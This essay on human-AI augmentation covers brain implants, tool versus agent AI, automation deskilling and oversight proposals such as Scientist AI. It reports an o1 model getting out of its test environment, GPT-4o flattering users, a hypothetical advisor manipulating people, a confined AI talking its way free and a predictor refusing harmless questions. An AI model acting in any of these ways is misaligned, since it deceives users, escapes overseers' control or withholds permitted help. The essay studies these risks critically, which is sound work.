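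A better reply from defenders of implants is that words may be a poor way to express what people think. An architect who can picture a house might need an hour to describe it, and an implant that could read the picture would save most of that hour. Zheng and Meister doubt that the picture is as detailed as it seems. People feel they see a whole scene clearly, but they can report very little of it when tested. Nobody knows how much more an implant could extract, because none can yet read ideas this way.

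In many tasks, sending the message takes little of the total time. Doctors using AMIE, for example, typed about 18 words per case and received about 480 in reply. Typing at 40 words a minute would take them 27 seconds, and reading the answers at an ordinary 240 words a minute would take two minutes. An implant that sent the questions instantly would shorten the exchange by less than a fifth, and the saving would be an even smaller share if the time spent thinking about the patient were included.

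### Reading, writing and thinking better

All the speeds so far are for reading from the brain. Implants can also write to it by stimulating neurons. Sharlene Flesher and colleagues did this in 2021 for a paralyzed man who controlled a robotic arm with an implant. When the arm touched something, electrodes in his brain made him feel it in his hand, and his median time to move an object fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2. Neuralink is working on an implant called Blindsight that would stimulate the brain to restore some vision.

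Neither kind of implant necessarily improves thought. A man who can feel a robotic hand has better information about the hand, but he reasons no better than before. The experiments that come closest to enhancing thought concern memory. In 2018, Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues studied 25 people who already had electrodes in their brains to treat epilepsy. A computer stimulated the temporal lobe when it predicted that someone would fail to memorize a word, and this improved recall by about 15%. That is a real gain on an intellectual task, but epilepsy often damages memory, so the stimulation may have restored some of what the patients had lost.

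No published trial has shown that a brain implant raises a healthy person's intellectual performance. This is only weak evidence that implants can't do so, because companies have been giving them to patients and hardly anyone has tested them in healthy people. Chang-Hwan Im, a biomedical engineer writing in Hankyung (2026), concludes that the technology is restoring abilities before it enhances them. UNIAN reports that Neuralink plans to start putting implants in healthy people by 2030.

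### Would a healthy person want one?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted in *Superintelligence* (2014) that brain implants could join people and machines more closely. Brain surgery can cause infection and bleeding, and electrodes can move. He also cited Parkinson's patients whose verbal fluency and memory were worse after they received implants. A severely disabled person may reasonably accept such risks, but a healthy person would need a very large benefit to justify them.

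Neuralink says it has recorded no serious adverse events caused by its device, but with 21 participants, the true rate of such events could still be as high as about 13%. Some of the device's threads pulled back from the first participant's brain, leaving 10 to 15% of his electrodes working. He could still control a cursor, and the company says it improved the signal in most later participants.

Defenders of brain implants expect the surgery to become safer. In June 2026 Neuralink inserted threads through the brain's protective membrane without cutting it open. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a more distant possibility, in which surgeons would place lab-grown neurons on the brain's surface. The neurons would grow into the brain, and a device would record their activity with a camera or electrodes and stimulate them with light. The patent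 doesn't show that this method works. Altman has said he would not have anything implanted in his head, which may explain why Merge Labs prefers ultrasound.

Bostrom also thought that healthy people could get most of the benefits through their eyes and hands. The retina sends nearly ten million bits a second, and a large part of the brain already specializes in interpreting them. Sending in more data would not help people think faster unless the rest of the brain could use it. Musk can answer that he is mainly concerned with output, where hands are slow. But if Zheng and Meister are right, bypassing the hands would gain very little.

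Bostrom's last objection is to the hope that implants could send ideas directly from one mind to another. Computers can exchange files because they share formats, but each brain develops its own way of representing concepts, based on its experience. Defenders can point to the decoders that learn from many brains at once, and Bostrom himself allowed that a brain might learn to use an implant's signals. The decoders are encouraging for movement, because people have similar bodies and an engineer can see which way someone was trying to move. Matching two people's ideas of justice would be much harder, because nobody can observe the correct match to train a decoder on.

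### Which side does the thinking?

Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, uses it to play chess. In *The Merge*, Vance describes him looking at the board on his laptop, planning an attack and moving the pieces with his mind. The implant does for him what a hand does for other players. If he used it to enter a chess engine's moves instead, it would transmit just as many bits, but the engine would do the planning.

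A Neuralink experiment in October 2026 went further in that direction. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* describes a participant who could think "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, which an agent based on the AI model Grok then carried out on his computer. Neuralink presented this as an early example of what a faster link would make possible. The system is very useful to someone who can't use a keyboard, but the agent is autonomous, and the participant could have typed the same instruction if his hands had worked.

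The decoder may also determine some of what the user writes. BrainGate's system passes the letters it detects through a language model that predicts what the user meant, and OpenAI expects future interfaces to need AI that can interpret intent from "limited and noisy signals". Suppose a user supplies 3.3 bits a second, as in Neuralink's typing, and a model expands this into text at 140 words a minute. By the estimate in the table, the text contains 11.7 bits a second, so the model has supplied over 70% of them. It may still have guessed exactly what the user wanted to write, and the user can correct it. But then the user is checking a machine's suggestions, as doctors do with AMIE, and the speed of the text overstates how much information the link carries from the user.

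An implant that could write ideas into the brain would make the checking harder. Altman complained in 2017 that social media feeds determined how people felt and that he had trouble resisting them, although he could at least put down his phone. No implant can yet give someone a finished idea, but if one could, its user might not be able to tell its suggestions from their own thoughts.

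## Would an amplifier remain a tool under human direction?

A doctor can ignore AMIE's suggestions because AMIE only produces text and the doctor treats the patient. Supporters of tool AI want to keep far more capable machines in the same position, answering and advising while people act. The best-known version of the proposal comes from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) assessed the institute, which hoped to design a superhuman AI with goals people could safely let it pursue. He put the chance of disaster from such a machine at over 90%, even if a hundred highly qualified people had checked the design. He also criticized the institute for overlooking tool AI, which he considered safer.

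### Advice without action

Karnofsky's example of the alternative was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one, and the driver can change the settings, ask for another route or ignore it. Karnofsky described such a program as two steps:

1. Calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the data.
2. Explain the result to the user, including what the action would probably cause.

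An agent makes the same calculation as a tool but then acts on the result. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate calculating from acting in nearly all existing software. IBM's Watson, which answered aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily have listed its candidate answers with their scores. A tool in his sense differs from a dangerous agent locked in a box because it has no overall aim, and so no reason to mislead anyone. If it needs more data, it can recommend collecting some.

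Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that explaining the result is much harder than it sounds. Deep Blue's full reason for moving a pawn was a search through billions of move sequences. A future machine might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could check unaided that the protein would fold as predicted. Programmers would then have to make the machine choose explanations people can follow, which requires a way to measure how good an explanation is.

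Suppose a machine must both report accurately and get results. If a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, the machine could tell him that he will certainly die soon, leading him to kill himself. His death would make the report accurate and eliminate the disease at no cost. If programmers instead reward only good outcomes, the machine may do better by telling the user something false that leads him to one. Yudkowsky argued that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase that has yet to be turned into a design, though he did not claim that any particular failure was certain.

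These failures require a machine that chooses its words by predicting their effect on the listener, which Google Maps doesn't do. But Yudkowsky also denied that Google Maps is typical of software. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without anyone's approval, and people mostly notice the programs that wait for it.

### When the search itself is the danger

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that leaving out the second step may not make a machine safe if the first step is powerful enough. A strong search can find an answer that passes the test in a way nobody intended. For example, Ashby's solver might have met its crime target by stopping crimes from being recorded. The search can also find plans for improving itself, such as getting more computing power.

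One of Bostrom's examples was a program that evolved electronic circuits by trial and error. Researchers used it to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, but left out a component they thought essential. The program succeeded anyway, and the researchers eventually discovered that the tracks on the circuit board were acting as an aerial, picking up signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory.

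The oscillator is good evidence that searches find unintended answers, but weaker evidence that they seize resources. The program only tested circuits, as its designers had programmed it to, and the designers had connected it to real hardware and rewarded only the output. A program that worked on stored data could not have used the neighbouring computers, though it could still have recommended a harmful plan.

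*Tools want to become agents* makes a simpler argument about the user's incentives. When a user asks a tool for the best plan given their resources, the most capable of those resources may be the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. The user can refuse, but only by accepting a plan that the tool rates as worse.

### Why agents might outcompete tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argues that agents will beat tools at both acting and thinking. One reason is that customers prefer agents. Drivers, for example, would rather arrive without driving than get good directions. Requiring a person to approve each step also slows the machine down. If approval takes half the time of every decision in a trading system, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the system's speed, while a rival who removes the approval avoids that limit.

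Gwern's less obvious argument is that an agent has an advantage in thinking, because it can choose which data to examine, which experiment to run next and how long to work on each part of a problem. Suppose a learner has to find the point on a scale of 1,000 at which the answer changes from no to yes. If it chooses its own questions, it can halve the range each time and finish in ten, as in Ashby's fastest search. If it gets answers at random points, it will need about a thousand to be equally precise. Medical researchers use the same advantage when they stop a trial early because the result is already clear.

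Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent can do everything a tool can, and sometimes more, because it can always choose to only answer questions. Gwern notes that the agent must first have learned when not to act. The proof leaves out why someone would want a tool, which is to rule out the additional actions, so an agent may perform at least as well on the task and still be worse for its user.

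Supporters of tool AI can accept much of Gwern's argument about thinking, because many of the choices Gwern lists take place inside the computer. For example, a program can choose which part of a picture to examine without affecting anything in the outside world. The argument is stronger when learning requires experiments in the world, because a person must then either approve each experiment or let the machine proceed without approval.

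Gwern doubts that even Google Maps is a clear example of a tool. When enough drivers follow its directions, they change the traffic it is predicting, and routes that are best for each driver can slow traffic across the whole area. The drivers may have approved every turn they took without approving the slowdown that resulted.

### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questions whether anyone needs a single general agent. He describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each of which does a task and stops. One of those tasks is developing new services.

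Drexler's clearest example is translation. A superb translator would need to know a great deal about history, psychology and engineering, but its task would still end when it returned the translated text. Separate systems would improve it between versions, so it would not have to modify itself. Drexler treats cancer research the same way. Different systems model cells, design experiments and compare funding proposals, while doctors, regulators and patients keep the powers they already have. Nobody orders a machine to cure cancer, an order that critics of AI agents worry might lead it to kidnap people for experiments.

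Drexler also answers Yudkowsky's worry about manipulation. A machine can rank plans by what would happen if someone carried them out, without ranking its messages by how likely they are to persuade. The distinction is real, but Drexler admits that competition may favour appealing messages, and this has already happened. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training.

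Drexler separates tactics from strategy when he considers the pressure to remove people from decisions. In missile defence or high-speed trading, whoever waits for a human decision may lose, so he expects machines to take control. Strategy leaves more time. Officials have revised American nuclear strategy over decades, even though it provides for a very fast response. He argues that a machine able to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so leaders can choose among them and will want to keep that authority.

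This is a good answer for decisions that are few and slow. But Drexler adds that a leader short of time could scan the options and make "a quick, gut choice", which is close to Lem's supervisor tossing a coin. Tactical decisions also add up, so a company that lets machines set each price and approve each purchase has already let them decide much of its strategy. Drexler also concedes that anyone with access to all these services could use them to build a dangerous general agent, and he relies partly on other AI services to guard against one.

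### What the agents of 2025 and 2026 have shown

Karnofsky was right that the same system can usually run as either a tool or an agent. A language model that drafts an email for someone to send can also send it, once a programmer connects it to the mailbox. But because somebody can make that change in an afternoon, the distinction offers less protection than it seemed to in 2012.

He also thought people should expect advanced AI to work as a tool by default, but that is no longer true in programming. He et al. studied a software company where AI came to write most of the proposed changes. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, says the laboratories are making AI more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. The page is part of a campaign against superintelligence, but on this point it agrees with what the laboratories advertise.

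The same page mentions a test in which OpenAI's o1 model got out of its test environment to fix something broken. This is closer to Bostrom's argument than the oscillator was, because the model used a route its testers had not meant to leave open. However, o1 was already working as an agent that could run commands, so the test does not show that a model limited to answering questions would do the same.

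The economic half of Gwern's argument has held up well for software. In METR's second trial, some developers worked on other things while an agent ran, which they could not have done if they had needed to approve every step. The half about learning is harder to judge. Laboratories first train a language model to predict a fixed body of text, without letting it act, and this gives it most of its knowledge of the world. They then have it attempt tasks and reward success, which makes it much better at long pieces of work. Gwern also counts imitating human text as learning from agents, but that definition is so broad that it is hard to imagine a result that would count against the claim.

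Drexler expected many specialized systems, but the market has produced a few general models that translate, program and suggest diagnoses. That weakens his account of how people would keep each system narrow. His claim that a system can have broad knowledge without lasting goals has held up better. OpenAI's mathematical model usually got one prompt, produced one manuscript and stopped, which is much more like a service than an agent with a plan for the world.

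### The Turing Trap

Companies might choose to replace workers rather than augment them, even when augmentation would create more wealth. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson explains that this choice affects power as well as income, because people who do something new with a machine are still necessary and can insist on a share of the proceeds. If the machine copies what they already do, its owner can manage without them.

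A fully automated economy could still share its wealth widely, but the people living on their share would have little to bargain with if the owners decided to stop sharing. Brynjolfsson calls this position the Turing Trap, after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. He calls it a trap because people who have lost power have no way to improve their situation.

He thinks several groups automate more than is good for society. Researchers like to copy human abilities because a person doing the task proves that it is possible. Managers see that wages are their largest cost, and they can easily test a machine that takes over one existing task. American tax law also encourages automation, with a top federal rate of 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. If a town loses its jobs, its residents suffer much of the harm from addiction and crime, and the company that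 automated does not.

To show what imitation misses, Brynjolfsson imagines that Daedalus, the legendary inventor, had automated every job in ancient Greece. People would have had endless leisure and free clay pots, but no modern medicine. He adds that 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. The example is persuasive about long-run wealth, but less so about whether people would do the new jobs this time, since a machine that can learn old tasks may learn new ones just as quickly.

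Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb replied in *Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023) that the same machine can automate one person's skill and augment another's. London taxi drivers spend years memorizing the city's streets. Navigation software automated that skill, which allowed many people who lacked it to drive passengers for a living. If engineers had refused to automate it, they would have protected the taxi drivers at other people's expense.

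This is a strong objection to judging a technology by whether it copies a human ability, but a weaker one to the worry about power. The new drivers have work, but they depend on the software's owner, who can easily replace them because the skill is no longer scarce. A 2025 study of American payroll records by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen also fits the theory. Employment of the youngest workers fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than to augment it. Other causes, such as higher interest rates and earlier overhiring in software, may explain part of the fall.

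The dispute also complicates the phrase "human direction". An employer may fully control a machine that its employees cannot question. For the employees, the machine is an autonomous system, even though a person decides what it does.

### Who leads the research at the laboratories?

AI companies are a useful test of whether people keep directing work that machines can do, because these companies have the best machines and strong reasons to use them. In June 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People there were evidently still directing most of the work months after they had stopped writing most of the code, but their share of the direction was falling quickly.

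Anthropic produced these figures itself, using its own models to rate the work. The company sells Claude, so a high number is good advertising, though it also supports Anthropic's public warnings about the pace of AI. People still supervised the work that Claude led.

A rise in Claude's share does not necessarily mean that people lead less than before. Suppose people led 100 projects in both February and August, and by August Claude led another 35 that nobody would otherwise have had time for. Claude's share would be 35 out of 135, or 26%. Claude would have extended the research without displacing anyone from directing it. But if the total had stayed at 100, the same 26% share would mean that people had given up 26 projects.

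In the same month, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that does well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction, while people set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully still needed human intervention. This division of work resembles the one Drexler recommended, in which people choose the strategy and machines do the rest, though Licklider expected that kind of partnership to be temporary.

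Neither company's figures show how much the supervision achieves. It would help to know how often supervisors overruled the machine and how often they were right to, because having a supervisor who never changes anything is not evidence that a human is directing the machine.

### Bainbridge's ironies

People who keep the right to overrule a machine can still lose the ability to do it well. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, explained how in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a plant because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

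Monitoring a machine is difficult because nobody can pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. A good automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the controller no longer can. And if engineers installed the machine because it weighs more information than a person, and faster, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. Like Lem's advisers, the operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable.

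Taking over from an automated system is difficult because skills fade without practice. The machine usually fails in unusual conditions, when the operator needs more skill than normal. The operator also has to know what the plant has been doing, and people learn that largely by controlling it. Bainbridge noticed that the first automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, which their successors would never have done.

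She thought the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because they give operators the least practice. She proposed letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or having them practise on a simulator. She recognized that a simulator can't prepare anyone for a fault its designers did not imagine.

Not all of this applies to an amplifier. A doctor can take an hour to read AMIE's list, so she hardly faces the problem of staying attentive to a dial that barely moves. But the loss of practice could be just as serious, and researchers have begun to measure it.

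### Doctors and students without the machine

Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) ran the before-and-after study in which doctors' unaided detection rate fell. They compared the 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors used the software for only some examinations after its introduction, and the study excluded those.

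| Examinations | Found an adenoma | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 226 of 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 145 of 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 186 of 734 | 25.3% |

The confidence interval for the six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 examinations, so they had not simply failed to learn.

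In the last row of the table, doctors with AI found adenomas less often than doctors had found them unaided a few months earlier, although randomized trials show that such software usually helps. This is a reason for caution, because the later patients may have had fewer adenomas or the doctors may have been busier. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything. The Norwegian study by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed doctors after withdrawing the software and found no clear loss of skill. A large loss within three months therefore seems doubtful, but a small or slow one remains quite possible.

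Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a randomized experiment, published in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they sat an exam without notes or computers. Some classes practised with only their books, some with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, and some with a version that gave hints prepared with teachers' help and was designed not to reveal the answer.

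| Practised with | Practice score, against books only | Exam score, against books only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor with hints | 127% higher | No clear difference |

Students with the ordinary chatbot did better while using it but worse on the exam, when they no longer had it, and they did not realize that they had learned less. Many had just asked it for the answers. The version that gave hints avoided this harm but did not raise exam scores, even though practice scores more than doubled. A tool can evidently improve a person's performance a great deal without improving their own skills.

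The exam came right after the practice, so it did not measure what students remembered months later. The chatbot got only about half of the problems right, and a newer model would do better. Greater accuracy might help students who study its solutions and hurt those who copy them. The experiment measured a failure to learn, whereas the Polish doctors may have lost a skill they already had.

A smaller experiment on adults had a similar result. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it write the code. By contrast, Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that 194 Harvard students learned more than twice as much physics from a carefully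 designed AI tutor as they did in an active classroom, and in less time.

These results are compatible. The machine harms learning when it takes over the step the person needs to practise, and it can help when it makes the person do that step. Gutoreva and colleagues warn that if people leave evaluation to machines for long enough, recovering independent judgement may become prohibitively difficult. They offer no data of their own on this, and the longest of these studies lasted months, too short to show effects over a career.

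### When correction weakens

A closer connection between person and machine could make correction faster, as Licklider hoped, but it could also spread mistakes faster. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) classifies human–AI pairs by how capable the AI is, how much the two exchange, and how strongly the person's feedback controls the interaction. A robot vacuum cleaner is an "instrumental" partner because its owner keeps control and the vacuum contributes little. A language model is usually a "cooperative" partner. In "integrated" pairs, which future brain implants might allow, decisions are spread across both the person and the AI, so neither makes them alone.

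Solé and colleagues consider integrated human-machine pairs the most scalable and also the most fragile. A tight connection catches errors early if the person keeps monitoring and correcting the machine, but it feeds errors back and enlarges them if the person stops. They have in mind someone who is lonely or emotionally attached to a chatbot that always agrees, and they stress that this can happen to intelligent people too.

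A simple model shows how sharp the change can be. Let *e* be the size of an error in the conversation. In each exchange the machine builds on what the person said and multiplies the error by *g*, and the person then removes a share *c* of it. The next error is

*e*′ = *g*(1 − *c*)*e*,

so it shrinks only if *c* is greater than 1 − 1/*g*. Suppose *g* is 1.2, a number chosen only for illustration, which puts the limit at about 17%. A person who corrects 25% of the error each time reduces it to about a third after ten exchanges. A person who corrects 10% lets it more than double. More exchanges per hour speed up both outcomes.

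Solé and colleagues placed systems in their conceptual classification by judgement and did not measure how often close partnerships break down. Their argument still exposes a gap in the case for brain implants. Supporters expect a faster link to give people more control, but it would do so only if people used it to correct the machine.

### What would keep an amplifier a tool

An amplifier remains a tool only while several conditions hold together, and in late 2026 they hold unevenly.

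| Condition | How well it holds |
|---|---|
| The machine waits for a person's approval before acting | Easy to arrange, but at the company He and colleagues studied, about a third of changes had no human review |
| The machine does not choose its words to win approval | Doubtful for commercial chatbots whose makers train them on users' ratings |
| The person can test the answer | Good for formal proofs, partial for programs, poor for diagnoses and economic plans |
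| The person keeps practising without the machine | Uncommon, although doctors and programmers could do it |
| The person can afford to refuse | Weak wherever rivals gain by acting faster |

Approval is the easiest condition to meet, but it achieves little without the others. The advisers in Lem's story had an emergency brake and still approved the tooth medicine. A good test can make up for a loss of skill. For example, a mathematician who can't follow a proof can still check it with Lean. In fields like medicine, where no such test exists, the person's own judgement is the only check, so practice matters most there.

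Individuals can arrange most of these conditions for themselves, but not the last one. A trading firm that involves a person in every decision will lose money to firms that don't. A rule that applies to everyone removes that disadvantage. Airlines have to carry pilots, so none can undercut the rest by flying without them. Gwern observes, though, that human error now causes most airline accidents and that it is unclear whether pilots make flying safer overall. Regulators also require pilots to practise emergencies in simulators, as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators. By contrast, doctors and programmers who work with AI rarely have to show that they can still do the job without it.

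## Could augmentation take the place of autonomous superintelligence?

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought that people working closely with computers might become superhumanly intelligent before any machine did alone. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. A computer could "wake up", a large network could "wake up" along with its users, people could join with computers so closely that they counted as superhuman, or biologists could improve the brain. He expected at least one of these to succeed by 2030.

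Vinge used "intelligence amplification" (IA) for work on networks and on closer links between people and computers. Like other supporters of IA, he expected it to be easier than artificial intelligence, because someone building a mind from scratch would first have to find out what people are. One project he recommended was letting teams of people and computers play in chess tournaments, and Kasparov arranged this five years later.

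Language models have weakened this argument. Engineers trained them on human writing and so obtained many human abilities without first working out what people are or how those abilities work. Amplification still has an advantage wherever people know things that nobody has written down, but a smaller one than Vinge assumed.

Vinge had also hoped amplification would be safer, but he admitted he could not show this. One of his reviewers warned that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge thought a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an amplified human one, because evolution has left people with a deadly attitude to competition. He also thought a mind that kept growing might come to feel little kinship with the person it had once been. Amplification as he describes it is therefore a second way to reach superintelligence, and it doesn't guarantee that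 ordinary people will keep setting the aims.

He also didn't think governments could prevent superintelligence, because each advance in automation brings such an advantage that if one country banned it, another would get it first. He thought confining the machine would fail too. A mind running a million times faster than its guards would have almost two years to think during each of their minutes, and could eventually come up with "helpful advice" that would set it free.

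### Four ways to keep people in charge

More recent writers have tried to describe powerful machines that would help people without replacing them. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should allow AI tools but block autonomous general systems. He is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict without pursuing goals. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), who work at Meta, argue that people and AI systems should do AI research together. *Cyborgism*, a 2023 essay by Nicholas Kees Dupuis and the pseudonymous researcher janus, proposes using language models as extensions of a researcher's thought.

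| Proposal | What the machine does | What people keep | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's tool AI | Any work that does not need high autonomy, generality and intelligence all at once | The important decisions | Systems that combine all three, and computing above a cap |
| Scientist AI | Estimates how likely claims and harms are | The choice of goals and actions | Rewarding the predictor for what its answers cause |
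| Co-improvement | Shares every stage of AI research | A part in every stage | Nothing |
| Cyborgism | Proposes ways to continue a text | The direction, and the choice among proposals | Handing the research to an agent, though only as a matter of practice |

Only Aguirre's proposal would stop anyone else from building an autonomous superintelligence. The other three describe something to build instead, and they depend on developers preferring it.

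### Aguirre's limits

Aguirre sees the danger in AI systems that are highly autonomous, broadly general and highly intelligent, because that combination would let them replace people entirely. He regards systems such as self-driving cars and AlphaGo as manageable because each lacks at least one of these properties. A self-driving car acts by itself but does only one job, and AlphaGo played superhuman Go but nothing else.

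Aguirre would use the law to discourage developers from building this combination. A company that built such a system would face strict liability, so it would have to pay for any harm even if no one could prove it had been careless. It would face only ordinary liability if it showed that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that people could reliably control it. Courts could also halt dangerous work before any harm occurred.

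A limit on computing backs up the liability rules. No AI system could use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in total, including its training, or run faster than 10²⁰ operations a second. Aguirre roughly equates that speed to about 100,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. He thinks governments could enforce the limit because very few companies make such chips, and the chips can transmit information about themselves. For example, an inspector can send a chip a signal and time its signed reply. If the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light.

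A fixed cap on computation restricts developers less as programs become more efficient. Aguirre cites a study which found that the computing needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a system that once took 10²⁷ operations to build would take about 10²⁵ five years later, so regulators would have to keep lowering the cap. Aguirre accepts this and expects caps mainly to buy time.

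The exemption for passive systems is the weaker part of the plan. It would allow a highly intelligent adviser on every subject, as long as it did not act. But Aguirre concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to build one that people can't easily turn into an agent. He suggests training systems to plan only a short way ahead, or to avoid questions about what to do. An adviser that avoids those questions would be much less useful to a doctor or a government.

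Aguirre acknowledges that cures for many diseases would come later without autonomous superintelligence, though he thinks tools in the hands of existing scientists could achieve most of what people want from AI. His answer to whether society could manage even the permitted tools is "a clear...maybe", partly because they could help someone make chemical weapons. The caps and liability rules are still proposals, so nobody knows how companies would respond to them.

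### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio, whose work on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. He blames the usual training methods for giving machines aims nobody intended. In an interview for CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he compared these methods to paying drivers to arrive quickly and then putting speed detectors along the road, so that the drivers learn where the detectors are.

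Scientist AI would earn nothing for arriving. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a program that takes a statement and some context and estimates the probability that the statement is true. Its training differs from a chatbot's in two ways:

- The training data separate what people claim from what is true. If someone writes online that a drug is safe, the program learns that a certain person wrote this on a certain date. Whether the drug is safe remains a question for it to answer, so it can explain human opinions and desires without copying them.
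- Nothing that happens as a result of an answer affects the training. The program improves only by accounting better for a fixed body of data, so training never favours an answer because it persuaded somebody. Bengio and colleagues call this "consequence invariance".

A predictor like this could still help to choose experiments. Suppose two theories are equally likely. One experiment has a 90% chance of a positive result if the first theory is true and a 10% chance if the second is, while another has chances of 60% and 40%. By Ashby's measure, the first experiment would supply on average about 0.53 bits of information about which theory is true, and the second only 0.03. A simple program can rank thousands of experiments this way using only the predictor's probabilities, and a scientist can then decide which to run. This answers part of Gwern's argument that learning well requires an agent,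 although somebody still has to do the experiment.

The predictor would also check its own answers. The odds of an event are *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is its probability. Before releasing an answer, the system compares the predicted odds of harm if it answers with the odds if it stays silent, and it withholds the answer if

log odds(harm if it answers) − log odds(harm if it is silent) > *α*.

Suppose answering raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%. The difference in natural logarithms is about 2.3, so a system with *α* set at 1 would say nothing. The rule measures the factor by which an answer multiplies the chance of harm, so a rise from one in a million to ten in a million counts the same. A cautious designer might like that, but the system could refuse many harmless questions unless someone sets *α* carefully.

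Bengio and colleagues offer a proof that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. A serious catastrophe would require many false answers that all erred in the same direction. Suppose a harmful plan could succeed only if the predictor underestimated the danger on 20 separate questions, with a one in ten chance of each error. The chance of all 20 errors would be one in 10²⁰ if they were independent, but could be as high as one in ten if a single flaw caused them all. The argument therefore depends on errors not being correlated in this way, and Bengio and colleagues think they won't be because nothing in the training rewards such correlation. That is plausible, but only experiments with a trained system could confirm it.

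The proof also does not address two important dangers, that people could use an honest predictor to do harm or build it into an agent. The third use that Bengio and colleagues proposed for Scientist AI in 2025 was to help build superintelligent AI more safely, so even its designers do not see it only as a replacement for superintelligence.

The full design did not yet exist in July 2026. Bengio and colleagues had specified what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but not a finished method for it. That month LawZero (2026) announced a gift of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA for training and testing the main components. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that other companies can attach to their models, and a model of its own may come later. *AI Safety* (2026) describes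 the predictor as such a guardrail, judging the likely effects of an agent's proposed actions, such as installing a software patch. LawZero's first product may therefore make autonomous systems safer to use, which is worthwhile but makes it easier to keep building them.

### Doing AI research together

Weston and Foerster object to self-improving AI, in which a machine does research on its own successors without human involvement. They want developers to train AI systems specifically to collaborate with researchers. Developers improved models' coding by writing tests of it and training the models to pass them, and Weston and Foerster would do the same for choosing a problem, designing an experiment or working out why it failed. People would take part at every stage, so they could steer the work and learn from it.

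Weston and Foerster claim that keeping people involved would be both the safest and the fastest way to superintelligence. The claim about speed matters because, if true, companies would keep people involved without a law requiring it. It holds as long as researchers' contributions outweigh the delays they cause. In chess, people stopped adding much once engines became strong enough, and Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects.

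Their goal is also hard to distinguish from the autonomous superintelligence they reject. They expect success to produce "a superintelligence system with ability to self-improve", yet they also want people to remain a necessary part of all decision-making. A system that can improve itself doesn't need people to improve it, so something else would have to keep them involved in its decisions.

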